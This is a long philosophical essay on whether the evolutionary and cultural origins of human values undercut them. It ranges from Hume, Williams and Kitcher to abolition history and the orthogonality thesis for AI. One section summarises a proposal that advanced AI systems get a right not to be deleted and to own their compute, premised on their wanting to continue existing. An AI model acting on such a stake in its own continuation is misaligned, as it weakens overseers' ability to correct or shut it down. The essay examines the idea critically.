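Hanson finds the first extreme hard to accept and knows of no principle for stopping somewhere in between. He is therefore tempted to side with selection, though he grants this may feel awkward. He asks what other principled options there are.

One of Hanson's readers replied by imagining two futures. In one, our descendants become small mouse-like animals that can't reason, and aliens who are fond of them carry them all over the galaxy for millions of years. In the other, our descendants are intelligent but far fewer, and the aliens confine them to Earth. The mouse-like animals are far more successful by the standard of natural selection, but the reader expected Hanson to prefer the intelligent descendants. Hanson could call that preference another error, but then he would have to treat almost everything he cares about as an error, and it is hard to see who would benefit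 from the evolutionary success.

The lack of a principled stopping place is also a weak reason for going to an extreme. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, but some men are bald. Selection also isn't the only deep cause of what we are. We owe our existence to chemistry and the sun's heat too, but nobody infers our real aims from them. If we should take our aims from selection but not from the sun, the reason must lie in something we already value.

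People sort these influences in ordinary life without a principle about causes. Suppose a judge learns that she gives harsher sentences when she is hungry. She will want to correct this because she cares about fairness. Her love for her son has a cause too, but she probably won't want to correct that. She uses her other values to tell the difference, as Street would expect. Another reader of Hanson's held a similar view, that a person can know her values are a complete accident and still apply them to the distant future, since there is no outside standard against it.

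But Hanson's problem remains, because values can only be applied where they give an answer. Two people who agree about hungry judges and sick children might extend their values to copied minds in different ways without either making a mistake. If their values don't settle the matter, they may have to pick without a reason, as the shopper does between two identical tins of soup, even though their options differ.

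## Can the history of a value count in its favour?

The history of a value may reveal what the value does for the people who hold it. If it still does this, they may have a reason to keep it. Philosophers call a history that gives such a reason a vindicatory genealogy. But a value isn't good merely because it is old or because it helped our ancestors survive.

Until fairly recently, most English-speaking philosophers expected a genealogy to count against a value. Kail (2021) recalls that the word used to make them think of Nietzsche, Foucault and "debunking". But Smyth (2023), in *Purity and Practical Reason*, suggests that favourable genealogies began with David Hume, and names Edward Craig and Bernard Williams as their best-known later authors. All three imagine a simplified human society and ask why its members would come to have a certain idea.

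### Property, knowledge and truthfulness

Hume's example was justice, by which he mainly meant respect for property. The people in his story care most about themselves and their families, and the things they need are scarce and easy to carry off. If anyone may take a neighbour's grain, nobody can count on eating what they grow, so everyone gains if they all leave each other's possessions alone. Hume thought people came to respect property without a formal agreement, in much the same way that two men in a boat pull their oars in time because each sees the other doing it. They would have no use for property if grain were as plentiful as air, or if they loved strangers as they love their children, but neither is true, so they have a reason to keep it.

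In 1990, Craig told a similar story about the concept of knowledge. A traveller wants to find out whether a bridge is still standing. Some people can tell her and others would only be guessing, so she needs a way to pick out good informants. She will also want to recommend informants to other travellers, who may be taking bigger risks than she is, so the group needs a label whose standard is strict enough for everybody. Craig thought the concept of knowledge grew out of this need, which would explain why we don't say that someone who made a lucky guess knows the bridge is standing.

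Williams's example, in his 2002 book *Truth and Truthfulness*, is closer to what we usually call a value. He imagines a small group that lives by hunting and gathering. A woman on the ridge can see a lion that a man by the stream can't, so they all do better if they share what they have seen. For this to work, each of them has to take some trouble to get things right and then say what they really believe. Williams called these two dispositions Accuracy and Sincerity.

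But everyone also has reasons to cheat. Checking takes effort, and a man who finds a tree full of honey may eat better if he says the valley is empty. Suppose he is honest only because honesty usually benefits him. The others know he is then least reliable when he has most to gain by lying, so they will doubt him whenever he reports an empty valley. They could punish liars, but first they would have to walk to the valley and look, which his report was meant to spare them. The group does much better if he hates lying for its own sake. Its members therefore have a reason to bring up their children to treat truthfulness as a terminal value, although it first mattered because the group needed information.

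Williams added that people must be able to make sense of the value from the inside, for example by connecting honesty with respect for the person they are talking to. Otherwise they would only be pretending to care about it because it was useful, and would stop when it wasn't.

The story gives us a reason to keep valuing truthfulness only if we still have the need it describes. In *Afterthoughts. Reply to Comments* (2012), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that we will have it for as long as people live together and depend on one another for information. He allows that "fully self-sufficient angels" would have no use for ethics, but people are unlikely to become that self-sufficient.

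Queloz turned such examples into a general method, which he calls pragmatic genealogy, in *The Practical Origins of Ideas* (2021). One tells a partly fictional, partly historical story about what might have driven people to develop an idea, in order to find out what the idea does for them. *When Genealogy is Called For* (2021), a chapter of the book, argues that looking at what the idea does today misses something when a practice is "self-effacingly functional", which roughly means that it meets a need only because people aren't thinking about the need. For example, honest people say that lying is wrong, and few mention that honesty helps supply people with information. A story about a group without the value makes the need easier to see.

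An invented story can show that people with a certain need would have a reason to adopt a value, but not that real people adopted it for that reason. Nor can it rule out that the value also served less attractive purposes. For example, a chief who wants his rivals to confess also has reasons to praise sincerity. Queloz therefore combines the simplified stories with documentary history, and in *Defending Genealogy as Conceptual Reverse-Engineering* he denies that his genealogies are fictions rather than historical explanations.

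### Nietzsche's unfavourable history

In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), Nietzsche also explained values by the needs they served, but his history is less flattering. Powerless people hated their masters and couldn't take revenge. They consoled themselves by calling the masters' strength evil and their own weakness good, and they called their inability to hit back forgiveness. On this account, praising forgiveness met a real need to feel superior to people they couldn't defeat. So showing that a value met a need isn't enough to vindicate it.

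Nietzsche's history is damaging because people who value forgiveness would be ashamed of the need it describes. A woman who realises that she forgave her brother only to look down on him will probably feel that her forgiveness is spoiled. Williams's account of why people need truthfulness has no such effect. A father who has read it can go on hating lies, and he has a new reason to teach his daughter to hate them.

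Sterelny and Fraser (2017), in *Evolution and Moral Realism*, draw a similar contrast between religion and morality. According to one theory, belief in watchful gods spread because it made people cooperate, but it would stop working if believers thought it was only a way to get people to cooperate. Moral rules can still work when people know their purpose. For example, a parent who asks "What if everyone did that?" is telling the child what the rule is for.

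Nietzsche wrote elsewhere that even if a morality had grown out of an error, this would leave the question of its value untouched. Someone could accept his account of forgiveness and still value forgiveness because it ends feuds.

### Ethics as a technology

Kitcher applies this approach to ethics as a whole in his 2011 book *The Ethical Project*, which he summarises in *Précis of The Ethical Project* (2012). He thinks our ancestors once lived in bands much like those of chimpanzees. They were psychological altruists, meaning that they adjusted their own wishes to what they saw others wanting, without hoping for a reward. This let them live together, but their altruism often gave way when there was tempting food or when the other animal belonged to a rival coalition. Kitcher calls these lapses altruism failures. Chimpanzees repair the damage by grooming each other, and at tense times, according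 to the *London Review of Books*, they may spend up to six hours a day huddled together.

Humans found an easier remedy when they learned to give themselves orders, such as "Don't do that!" At first they obeyed from fear of punishment, and later also from pride, loyalty and awe of unseen spirits. The earliest rules probably told people to share and not to attack each other. A band that cares whether everyone has enough will try to produce more, which may lead it to divide up the work and trade with a neighbouring band. Trade is possible only if people don't attack the traders, so the rules begin to protect some outsiders. Kitcher presents this last part only as a possible history, because there is too little evidence to establish what happened.

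On Kitcher's account, ethics is a social technology whose original function was to remedy altruism failures, and ethical progress means performing its functions better. He compares it to transport. Engineers who built faster cars solved some problems and created others, such as traffic, that called for further inventions, but they weren't approaching a predetermined perfect car. One of his examples of such progress comes from early law. The penalty for killing another man's child was once the death of the killer's own child, and punishing the killer instead was presumably an improvement. Kitcher calls a moral statement true if progress would lead people to adopt the corresponding rule and no further progress would lead them to drop it.

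Kitcher puts progress before truth because he can't find anyone in history who discovered a moral truth. His main example is John Woolman, an eighteenth-century American Quaker whose employer asked him to write a contract for the sale of an enslaved woman. Woolman wrote it but felt uneasy. When Röntgen discovered X-rays, he saw a screen glow, and we can explain how the rays made it glow. Kitcher sees no similar explanation of how the wrongness of slavery could have affected Woolman but not the thousands of people who did the same kind of work untroubled. Woolman also couldn't tell from the unease alone that it was a moral insight. He became sure only after long discussions with other Quakers and with defenders of slavery, and Kitcher concludes that the progress came from these discussions.

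A moral realist could answer that people use discussion to discover things they can't see, as mathematicians do when they check each other's proofs. The comparison wouldn't persuade Kitcher, because he rejects realism about mathematics too.

Sterelny and Fraser are more willing to call moral beliefs true. They count a moral rule as true if it belongs to one of the best available sets of rules for making cooperation profitable and stable. They compare moral beliefs to ancient astronomy. A sailor in the year 200 was wrong about what the planets were and what moved around what, but he could still navigate at night because his beliefs depended on where the stars actually were. Witch-hunters' beliefs had no such connection to the world, and burning people didn't save the harvest.

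Moral beliefs can depend on the facts in a similar way. People do better if they can recognise a trustworthy business partner. Those who live among families with different rules can also see which families get help when they are ill and which are stuck in feuds, so some rules spread because they support cooperation. Sterelny and Fraser expect many mistakes, since people also adopt rules to fit in with their neighbours, and elites bend them in their own favour. They suspect that moral beliefs may have been more accurate among small groups of foragers than in the first states.

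### Whose problem does the value solve?

A rule can solve one group's problem while harming another, and Kitcher's view that ethics exists to remedy altruism failures doesn't settle whose wishes count. Slavery solved a labour problem for plantation owners. They could have agreed with Kitcher about the function of ethics while denying that ignoring a slave's wishes was an altruism failure. Kitcher acknowledges that Woolman's contemporaries did deny it, and that the slaves had no part in the conversation.

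If the point of justice is mutual advantage, as Hume held, it offers least to those who most need protection. Hume accepted this uncomfortable consequence when he imagined rational creatures who lived among us but were too weak ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought we should treat them gently out of humanity, but that strictly speaking we would owe them no justice, because a convention with them would be of no use to us.

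An oppressive rule might even perform the original function well, since a terrified population may quarrel very little. The reviewer in the London Review of Books asks what Kitcher would say to someone who proposed to ease social tension through fascism or genocide.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan made a related criticism, accusing Kitcher of wavering between two functions, reducing the social harm caused by altruism failures and remedying the failures however much harm they do. Kitcher replies that social tension is like pain, and our limited altruism is like the infection that causes it. On this view, a dictatorship might reduce the tension, but it would leave our altruism as limited as before, just as a painkiller leaves an infection untreated. He adds that in a small band nobody could remedy limited altruism while ignoring some of the members, because they all needed one another.

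This works for a band of eighty people, but the rulers of a large state can ignore a poor minority for centuries if they have a reliable army. Kitcher regards such inequality as a distortion of the ethical project. He also points out that people all over the world now affect one another, so ignoring any large group is dangerous. But a group that is small and harmless can still be ignored safely.

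Kitcher also argues that anyone who wants to ignore whole classes of people would need a method of settling moral questions that fits this aim, and that such a method is very hard to find. The reviewer offers doing whatever the Führer says as a counterexample. Kitcher can object that this isn't a conversation, but then he has to explain why ethics must be one. The reviewer thinks the best reason for accepting Kitcher's view is that answering to each other is an attractive moral ideal. That may be true, but it is a moral judgement, which facts about prehistoric life could not establish.

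Sterelny and Fraser reply instead that the best rules produce gains that are "appropriately distributed, and hence stable", because almost everyone then has a reason to go on cooperating. Oppression wastes talent and needs a lot of guards. But if "appropriately" means in whatever way keeps people cooperating, a caste system that has lasted for centuries may pass the test. If it means fairly, we have to know what is fair before we can apply the test. They could say that a fairer society would be more productive than the caste system, which is probably right, but it would be strange if the wrongness of caste depended on how much a society produces.

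A rule's long survival is also weak evidence in its favour. Kitcher cites Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who showed that punishment can stabilise cooperation "or anything else" in sizable groups. A rule may survive because it benefits everyone or because the people it benefits punish anyone who breaks it. A detailed history of who enforced the rule can help us tell which explanation is right.

Williams suggested a useful test of a belief: whether people would give it up if they properly understood how they came to hold it. A wife who believes that husbands should make all the decisions may change her mind when she sees that husbands have always been the ones teaching it. People would probably still value truthfulness, even if it had lost them money. The test isn't perfect, since some people know exactly who taught them a belief and still agree with it.

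### Why should the original function matter now?

A thing's original function has no special authority over its later uses. Feathers probably kept animals warm before any could fly, but that doesn't make warmth more important than flight to a swallow. Adams (2012), in *Genealogies of Ethics*, finds a gap in Kitcher's account at this point. Kitcher quotes Adams's question of what, "if anything, has become of the function of ethics", and agrees that his own history is incomplete here.

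He answers that the problem remains. People are still altruistic enough to live together but not enough to do it easily, and anyone who wants to abandon ethics altogether needs to offer an alternative to living like chimpanzees. This is a good answer, but it relies on a present need and would be just as good if ethics had begun last year. The history helps us find out what ethics does, much as knowing why someone built a wall helps us guess what would happen if we knocked it down. But the reason for keeping ethics is the harm it would prevent in the future.

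History is even less help when the functions of ethics conflict. Once people had enough to eat, ethics gained the further function of encouraging them to develop their talents, which tends to favour the gifted and the rich. Kitcher would give priority to the original function and offer everybody an equal chance of a worthwhile life. But he presents this only as a proposal, because he thinks no expert can settle such questions for other people.

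Braddock and Rosenberg (2012), in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, doubt that the long-term progress Kitcher needs is likely. Cailin O'Connor and her co-authors accuse him of trying to derive what ought to be from what is. Kitcher replies that nobody starts from bare facts. People grow up with moral commitments and revise them as they learn more, including from history. This seems right, but it means a favourable history can persuade only those who already care about something the value achieves.

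### The hive again

Darwin's bee-people, whose killings he defended as good for the community, could also give a favourable history of their values, and it would have the same form as Williams's story about truthfulness. Suppose that the colony will starve unless the sisters kill their brothers before winter. A historian among them could explain how the need for honey led to the duty to kill, and why the sisters carry it out more reliably if they think it sacred.

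Sterelny and Fraser more or less accept this kind of result. They imagine a world where humans could cooperate only if they widely supported cruel punishments, and conjecture that our attitude to cruelty would then have been different. They take this as evidence that our moral beliefs respond to the facts about cooperation, and the same reasoning implies that the hive's belief responds to the facts about honey.

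Kitcher has more grounds to criticise the sisters, because the brothers presumably want to live and nobody responds to that wish. But he ties ethical truth to the conditions of human life, and bee-people who felt no sympathy for their brothers might never have had the problem that humans first used ethics to solve. He also accepts that different traditions could make progress forever without reaching agreement.

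A functionalist can say that none of this is an objection, because a practice can be justified by needs that only some people have. Norwegians need thick coats even though people in the Sahara don't. The comparison works well for truthfulness, which we need and angels could do without. It works less well for the sisters in Darwin's hive-bee example, who think it their duty to kill their brothers, because nobody in the Sahara has to freeze to keep a Norwegian warm. We could add a rule that a history vindicates a practice only if the people it harms could accept it too, which would let the brothers reject the killing. Most of us would want that rule, but we would base it on our belief in fairness, which the sisters may not share.

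### A contract with machines

*Against Coercion*, the 2026 paper on AI alignment, applies to AI systems the idea that morality is mutually beneficial cooperation. It proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract", under which advanced systems would have legal rights, including the right not to be deleted and the right to own the computing resources they run on. In return they would obey the law, pay taxes and contribute to science and the economy. The paper argues that such systems would then have little reason to risk a war with humans.

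The proposal makes several large assumptions about advanced AI systems. It assumes that they will be agents that respond to reasons and want to continue existing, that there will be many of them, so that they can restrain one another, and that they will keep needing people to run power grids and supply chains. If they stopped needing people, humans would be like Hume's weak creatures, with nothing to offer and no way to resist.

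The other hope in the paper is that AI systems will come to hold some human values as their own and choose to keep them. The paper's example is a pill that would make people stop caring about babies. Someone who cares about babies won't take it, even for a reward. This is close to Williams's point that truthfulness works best in people who value it for its own sake, but Williams could assume that his hunters would go on needing each other.

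## Does it matter whether values come from culture or from genes?

Williams's hunters had to teach their children to hate lying, whereas nobody has to teach a child to like sugar. Many values are probably partly innate and partly taught. A child may be born with a tendency to resent unfair treatment and learn from other people what counts as unfair. The child's values then depend on accidents in the history of both the species and the society. But people can argue about what they teach, and drop a rule when someone shows them what is wrong with it.

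### How values spread without genes

A child gets her genes once, from two people, but she can get ideas from parents, friends, teachers and strangers, and replace them at any age. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, lists some of the habits that researchers think guide this copying, including tendencies to copy the majority and people who are successful, prestigious or similar to oneself. A young hunter who copies the best archer in camp may therefore adopt the archer's religion as well as his grip on the bow.

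Cultural selection occurs when some ideas and customs become more common than others because people prefer to copy them or because the people who hold them do better. It can be much faster than genetic selection, since a custom can spread through a country within a few years. New customs also needn't arise at random, as mutations do. Someone can invent a rule to deal with a particular problem, try it for a season and give it up.

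Selection can also act on whole groups. Because punishment can sustain almost any custom, most groups in Boyd and Richerson's models get stuck with customs that don't benefit them. A few happen to adopt rules that make their members cooperate, and those groups outlast the others. On this account, the rules a group ends up with depend a good deal on the customs it started with.

Customs and genes can change each other, a process biologists call gene–culture coevolution. Dairy farming is the standard example. Once people kept cows, adults who could digest milk had an advantage, and genes for digesting it spread. Similarly, once groups punished selfishness, people who easily learned and followed rules would have left more descendants.

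An inherited feeling doesn't fully explain a moral rule. In 1891 the Finnish scholar Edvard Westermarck proposed that people evolved to feel no sexual attraction to those they grew up with, and that this feeling produced the taboo on incest. But the taboo applies to siblings, even those who grew up apart, rather than to everyone raised together. The feeling also gives a person no reason to object to what others do, just as people who dislike oysters don't try to ban them. Cofnas concludes that genes constrain morality only loosely, though he expects rules that frustrate many people's evolved desires to be less stable.

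### Dividing a day's wages

If culture shapes values, people in different societies should treat each other differently in the same situation. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) tested this with the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. One player receives a sum worth a day or two's wages and offers part of it to a second player, usually without knowing who that is. If the second player accepts, they split the money as proposed; if not, neither gets anything. Two players who cared only about money would settle on the smallest possible offer, because the second would gain nothing by refusing it.

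No society behaved like that. Average offers ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 per cent among the Lamelara of Indonesia, compared with about 44 per cent in industrial societies. Machiguenga families produce nearly everything for themselves, while the Lamelara hunt whales in canoes that need a dozen or more people. The researchers ranked the societies by how much they gained from working together and how much they relied on markets. These two rankings accounted for 68 per cent of the variation in average offers between groups. A player's age, sex and wealth did not predict their offer.

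The researchers didn't compare anyone's genes, but a genetic explanation of the differences is unlikely, because offers differed even among the Hadza of Tanzania, who offered 40 per cent on average in a big camp and 27 per cent in small ones.

It is less clear that the offers measure values. Among the Au and Gnau of New Guinea, players often refused offers of more than half. Accepting a large gift there creates an obligation that the giver can call in at any time. An American who understood that might refuse too. The researchers think players compared the game to a familiar situation, and some Orma players in Kenya named a related game after the village collections that pay for schools and roads. A Machiguenga man who offers a quarter may simply expect his neighbours to accept, since they turned down only one offer in 21. The study shows that societies differ in how people share with a stranger,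 and that the differences fit how they make a living. It can't separate what people care about from what they expect of each other, or show whether markets make people generous or generous people find it easier to trade.

### What 60 societies approve of

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) argue in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to problems of cooperation. They predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property. They tested this on 3,460 paragraphs about morality from anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies. In 962 cases, a paragraph showed whether people considered one of these behaviours good or bad, and in 961 of them they considered it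 good. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where stealing openly could win a man admiration because it showed that he wasn't afraid of the owner.

The 961 cases come from 60 societies. The researchers found approval of respect for property in 54 of them, but approval of fair division in only nine. They point out that a value may be missing because no anthropologist recorded it, and *Gods are watching and so what?* lists missing data among the known weaknesses of such databases. The test was also easy to pass, since the mere phrase "family loyalty" counted as approval. Still, if some societies despised people who helped their relatives, at least one of the 603 sources would probably mention it.

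Agreement of this kind doesn't show that the values are innate. Societies that face the same problem can invent the same solution, as they did with the roof. It also doesn't show that morality consists only of cooperation. The psychologist Paul Bloom, commenting on the study, notes that people everywhere also have moral views about sex and the treatment of corpses.

The more serious limit is that Curry and colleagues couldn't measure how people rank these values when they conflict. They had the impression that some societies put family before the group and others put the group first. They also noticed that societies which respected property differed over who could own what, and that some allowed slavery. Their study would have scored a slaveholding society that condemned theft the same on property as one without slaves.

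### Was abolition an accident?

In the late 1780s a small group in London began a campaign against the slave trade. Britain abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill uses this history to argue that people's values are much more fragile and dependent on history than they seem, as the careers charity 80,000 Hours summarises his argument. Yudkowsky and Soares give Christian universalism much of the credit for abolition. They suggest in *If Anyone Builds It* that this belief may also have helped Christianity to spread, because Christians who cared about the souls of distant strangers sent missionaries to save them.

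In 1944 the historian Eric Williams, later prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued that Britain gave up slavery less from conscience than because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were gaining ground. According to *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023), research in the 1970s disproved the claim about profits, since slavery remained lucrative well into the nineteenth century. The claim about ideas lasted longer. Most historians now at least imply that mass opposition to slavery wasn't inevitable.

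MacAskill relies heavily on the historian Christopher Brown, who called the origins of the British movement "deeply contingent" in 2006. Brown emphasises the American Revolution. Slavery had suited nearly everyone in the empire except the enslaved, so nobody with power had much reason to raise the subject. Then the colonists and the British fell out, and each side blamed the other for slavery. In an interview, *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown says that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century, and that no country abolished it without Britain's example or force. (Haiti is an awkward case for this last claim, because enslaved people there began a revolt in 1791 and ended slavery before Britain had banned even the trade.)

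But Brown is more cautious about values than MacAskill. He declines to call today's consensus against slavery unlikely or highly contingent, and he thinks nearly every moral tradition has regarded slavery as in some way against nature. Many people in eighteenth-century Britain were horrified when they learned about the slave trade but did nothing. He compares them to people today who know that meat involves cruelty and eat it anyway. If he is right, the American Revolution mattered more to people's willingness to act against slavery than to their belief that it was wrong.

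This also complicates the religious explanation. Christians had believed in the equality of souls for many centuries while owning slaves, and Quakers, who later led the campaign against slavery, owned slaves from the time they arrived in America. Belief in equality before God may have been necessary to turn them against slavery, but it wasn't enough.

Enslaved people had never needed persuading to oppose their own enslavement. MacAskill says little about their resistance because he is looking for the parts of the story that are hard to explain. He quotes Brown's remark that the causes of slave resistance "do not seem particularly mysterious," in a passage reproduced in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022). Focusing on what is hard to explain is a sensible way to choose what to study, but it makes opposition to slavery look more accidental than it was.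 Almost any history that included slavery would have included people who hated being slaves. But people can hate being slaves without believing that nobody should be a slave, and the spread of that broader belief is what needs explaining.

Argument seems to have helped turn people against slavery. Defenders of slavery had long said that slaves were captives from just wars whose captors had spared their lives. Brown says that people came to regard this as a convenient fiction in the mid-eighteenth century. They had good reason to, since European traders were buying people by the shipload and seldom asked how they had been captured. Natural selection couldn't have made people reject this bad argument within a few decades.

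### Does cultural change make moral beliefs more doubtful?

Parfit thought that cultural explanations threatened moral beliefs less than genetic ones did. He argued that if a belief spread because it helped communities to flourish, that doesn't obviously count against it. Cofnas replies that it makes no difference whether children got a belief from their parents' genes or from their parents' stories. If the belief helped a tribe to conquer its neighbours, it would have spread whether or not it was true.

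Leffler (2024), in *Contingency, sociality, and moral progress*, argues that culture makes the problem worse. Leffler is responding to Michael Huemer, an American philosopher who defends moral realism by pointing to moral progress. Over the last few centuries, societies across the world have turned against slavery, torture and the subjection of women. Genes can't have changed that quickly, and the changes fit together, so Huemer thinks people have been discovering moral truths.

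Leffler accepts that there has been moral progress and that genes don't explain it. But if so, our present views owe a great deal to social and psychological influences, such as a wish to agree with one's friends, and a realist has to explain how these are connected with moral truth. The argument is a version of Street's dilemma, aimed at realists who think that moral truths have no effects in the world and that we know them by rational intuition. Leffler thinks intuition explains the connection poorly because it doesn't predict when or where people will discover moral truths. By contrast, the hypothesis that trade makes countries more peaceful by improving their opinions of each other makes testable predictions.

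Enoch's appeal to the value of survival doesn't help here. Almost any moral view can become fashionable, so there is no single good that all fashions in opinion promote.

Leffler's argument is weakest in its use of "contingent". Leffler applies the word to influences that don't reliably lead to moral truth, but the history of abolition shows only that things might have gone differently. A belief with an accidental history can still be true, as Kekulé's belief that benzene is a ring was. Leffler could fairly answer that we can't test moral beliefs as chemists tested Kekulé's, but that is an old worry about moral knowledge, and the accidents of history add little to it. The argument also doesn't undermine every view of morality, since a constructivist, for example, can accept all of it and still say that slavery was wrong.

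Huemer's best evidence is that so many societies have changed in the same direction. Cofnas explains this without appealing to moral truth. He argues that large numbers of people gain from liberal values, and that life in rich, peaceful societies makes it easier to feel for others. Brown's history suggests a further doubt about whether these societies reached their views independently. If many countries gave up slavery under British pressure, Britain may well have been right, but we can't count each country's agreement as a separate judgment.

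### Rules with a purpose

Cofnas also describes a way culture could have led people towards moral truth. He starts from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's theory that our ancestors lived under dominant males, as chimpanzees do, until about 250,000 years ago. In Boehm's account, the other males then joined forces, overthrew them and agreed that no man could give orders to another and that hunters had to share their meat. The group mocked, shunned or occasionally killed those who broke these rules. People who internalized the rules got into less trouble and left more descendants, so humans evolved a conscience.

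The evidence is indirect. Nomadic foragers in Australia, Africa and South America all enforced equality among men in the twentieth century. In the Middle East, animal bones from 400,000 years ago have cut marks in many directions, as if several people had hacked at the carcass. The marks on bones from 200,000 years ago look like the work of one person, perhaps carving for everybody.

Boehm calls this process social selection. It differs from natural selection because the people doing the selecting had a particular kind of society in mind, much as a breeder has a particular kind of dog in mind. If they had worked out by reason that everyone's interests matter, and had punished anyone who ignored this, genes for a conscience would have spread partly because of a moral truth. Street could then no longer say that moral truths had no influence on selection.

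Cofnas thinks this probably didn't happen, because the rule-makers had simpler motives. Primates who resent being dominated tend to rise in rank and have more young, which helps explain why men who had lived under a bully wanted to get rid of him. Sharing meat protected every hunter against a bad week of hunting. These desires would have produced the same rules anyway, so a realist who also credits the rule-makers with knowledge of moral truth has to treat the match between that truth and their desires as a remarkable coincidence.

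The treatment of women supports his view. Foragers everywhere insisted on political equality among men but differed widely in how they treated women. Cofnas doesn't regard this as a serious problem for the realist, since early humans might have grasped only part of the truth. But it is just what we would expect if the men had been protecting themselves. Still, a selfish rule can have unselfish consequences once people have to defend it aloud. If a husband says that nobody may order him about, his wife can ask him to justify ordering her about.

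### If you had grown up somewhere else

The philosopher G. A. Cohen described a more personal form of the worry in 2000. As a student at Oxford, he came to accept the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, which students of his generation at Harvard mostly rejected. He could have gone to Harvard, and he suspected that he would have rejected the distinction there, although the arguments on both sides were available in both places. He saw that the same was true of people's religious and political convictions.

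This worry is harder to dismiss when values come from culture, because people with other upbringings exist, unlike Darwin's bee-people, and being raised in a different family would have been enough to make someone one of them. This matters if Mogensen is right that contingency troubles us because it resembles disagreement. The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that learning what caused a belief often adds little to our existing knowledge that intelligent people disagree with us. Vavova argues that learning what caused a belief matters only if it gives us good reason, independent of that belief, to think we are mistaken.

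Suppose a woman who thinks slavery is wrong realises that, as a planter's daughter in Jamaica in 1750, she would probably have thought it acceptable. She can point out that the planter's daughter lived on the profits of slavery and rarely if ever heard a slave speak freely. These are reasons to distrust that upbringing whatever one thinks of slavery, since we would distrust a witness in the same position about anything else. The abolitionists had mixed motives too. Thomas Clarkson, a leading organiser of the British campaign, hoped to make his name by it. But he could have made his name in other ways, whereas the planter's income depended on slavery being accepted.

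Cohen's case is more troubling because he had no such complaint against Harvard. Someone who learned to put her family before her village is in the same position when she meets an equally thoughtful person who learned the opposite. Neither of them was bribed or denied information. She needn't give up her view, but she has less reason to be sure that the other person is mistaken.

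## Does the contingency of human values show that an AI could have any goal?

Unlike a person raised in another country, an AI system has neither a human brain nor human ancestors. If human values depend on accidents of our history, it may seem that an AI could have any goal. The orthogonality thesis is the best-known claim of this kind, but the argument for it relies very little on human history.

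### The orthogonality thesis

The thesis comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that "more or less any level of intelligence" could go with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something valued for its own sake. One of his examples is an AI whose only final goal is to calculate more and more digits of pi.

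The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent machine whose main goal was to become unintelligent wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, calls this claim about possible minds "logical orthogonality". It uses "empirical orthogonality" for the further claim that realistic training and competition could easily leave a very powerful AI with an arbitrary goal.

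One can argue for the logical claim without relying on any facts about human evolution. Suppose a company pays a brilliant engineer to make as many paperclips as possible. She has to work out where to find ore, how to smelt it and how to keep her factories running. None of these calculations depends on why she wants the paperclips, so a machine that wanted them for their own sake could do the same ones.

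When Bostrom mentions evolution, he uses it to predict what other minds would value. He argues that an alien that evolved would probably care about food, injury and perhaps its young, whereas an artificial mind needn't care about any of them. This contrast would be even sharper if every evolved species had turned out exactly like us, so the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on human values being contingent.

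### From human history to machines

People do often argue from our history to the values of machines, however. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. History explains why humans value what they do.
2. So intelligence alone did not fix human values.
3. So equally intelligent minds could have other values.
4. So AI systems, which develop in a different way, probably will.

The evolutionary history of human values doesn't show that an AI could have any goal, because a belief can have a history and still be one that any good reasoner would reach. A boy may believe that seven times eight is fifty-six because his teacher made him memorize it, but he could also have worked it out. A moral realist who thinks that reason can motivate people may say the same about concern for strangers. They can accept everything biologists say about our past and still expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to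 recognize that suffering matters and act on it.

Bostrom can answer this realist through his definition of intelligence. He borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, so he would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, and Bostrom doesn't need to disagree, because the man could still be excellent at planning. Even if there are moral truths that move every fully rational being, a machine could likewise be very good at getting what it wants but unable to grasp them. The realist may doubt that anyone could build such a machine in practice, since understanding reasons may be part of what makes an intelligence general. But many intelligent people have been cruel, so the realist has to explain why intelligence would more reliably make machines moral.

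The third statement also goes beyond the second. Even if intelligence alone doesn't determine a creature's values, any process that produces intelligence might always produce something else with it, such as a need to get along with others. Showing that creatures can have values different from ours also doesn't show that they could have any values at all. Bees and lions differ greatly from us, but they too look for food and avoid injury. Natural selection has never produced an animal devoted to calculating pi, so its products can't show that such a mind is possible. The paperclip engineer is better evidence for that.

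The last step of the argument is the weakest. If scientists copied a person's brain into a computer, neuron by neuron, the copy would presumably start out with that person's values, no matter how many other kinds of mind were possible. So to know what an AI will probably want, we need to know how it acquires its goals.

### Arms without blood

In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares defend the last step by comparing minds with arms. Someone who knows a lot about biological arms but has never seen a robot arm might expect it to have soft skin so that it could bend, and veins full of oxygen-rich fluid to power it. Our arms have these features for good reasons, but those reasons are mostly about what evolution could easily build. Engineers use metal and electricity instead, and the robot arm works well without blood.

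On one account, our ancestors came to wince at other people's pain because they used their own brains to predict similar brains. Developers train an AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the system so that its outputs score better. The system doesn't start with a humanlike brain that it could use as a template. It can't predict how a person who stubs a toe will feel by imagining stubbing its own, because it has no toes, so it has to learn about human pain as a fact about something unlike itself.

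For the same reason, they doubt that we could simply raise an AI like a child. A kitten that grows up with puppies still becomes a cat. Human culture affected people as it did because of the details of human brains, and another species would have reacted differently to the same events.

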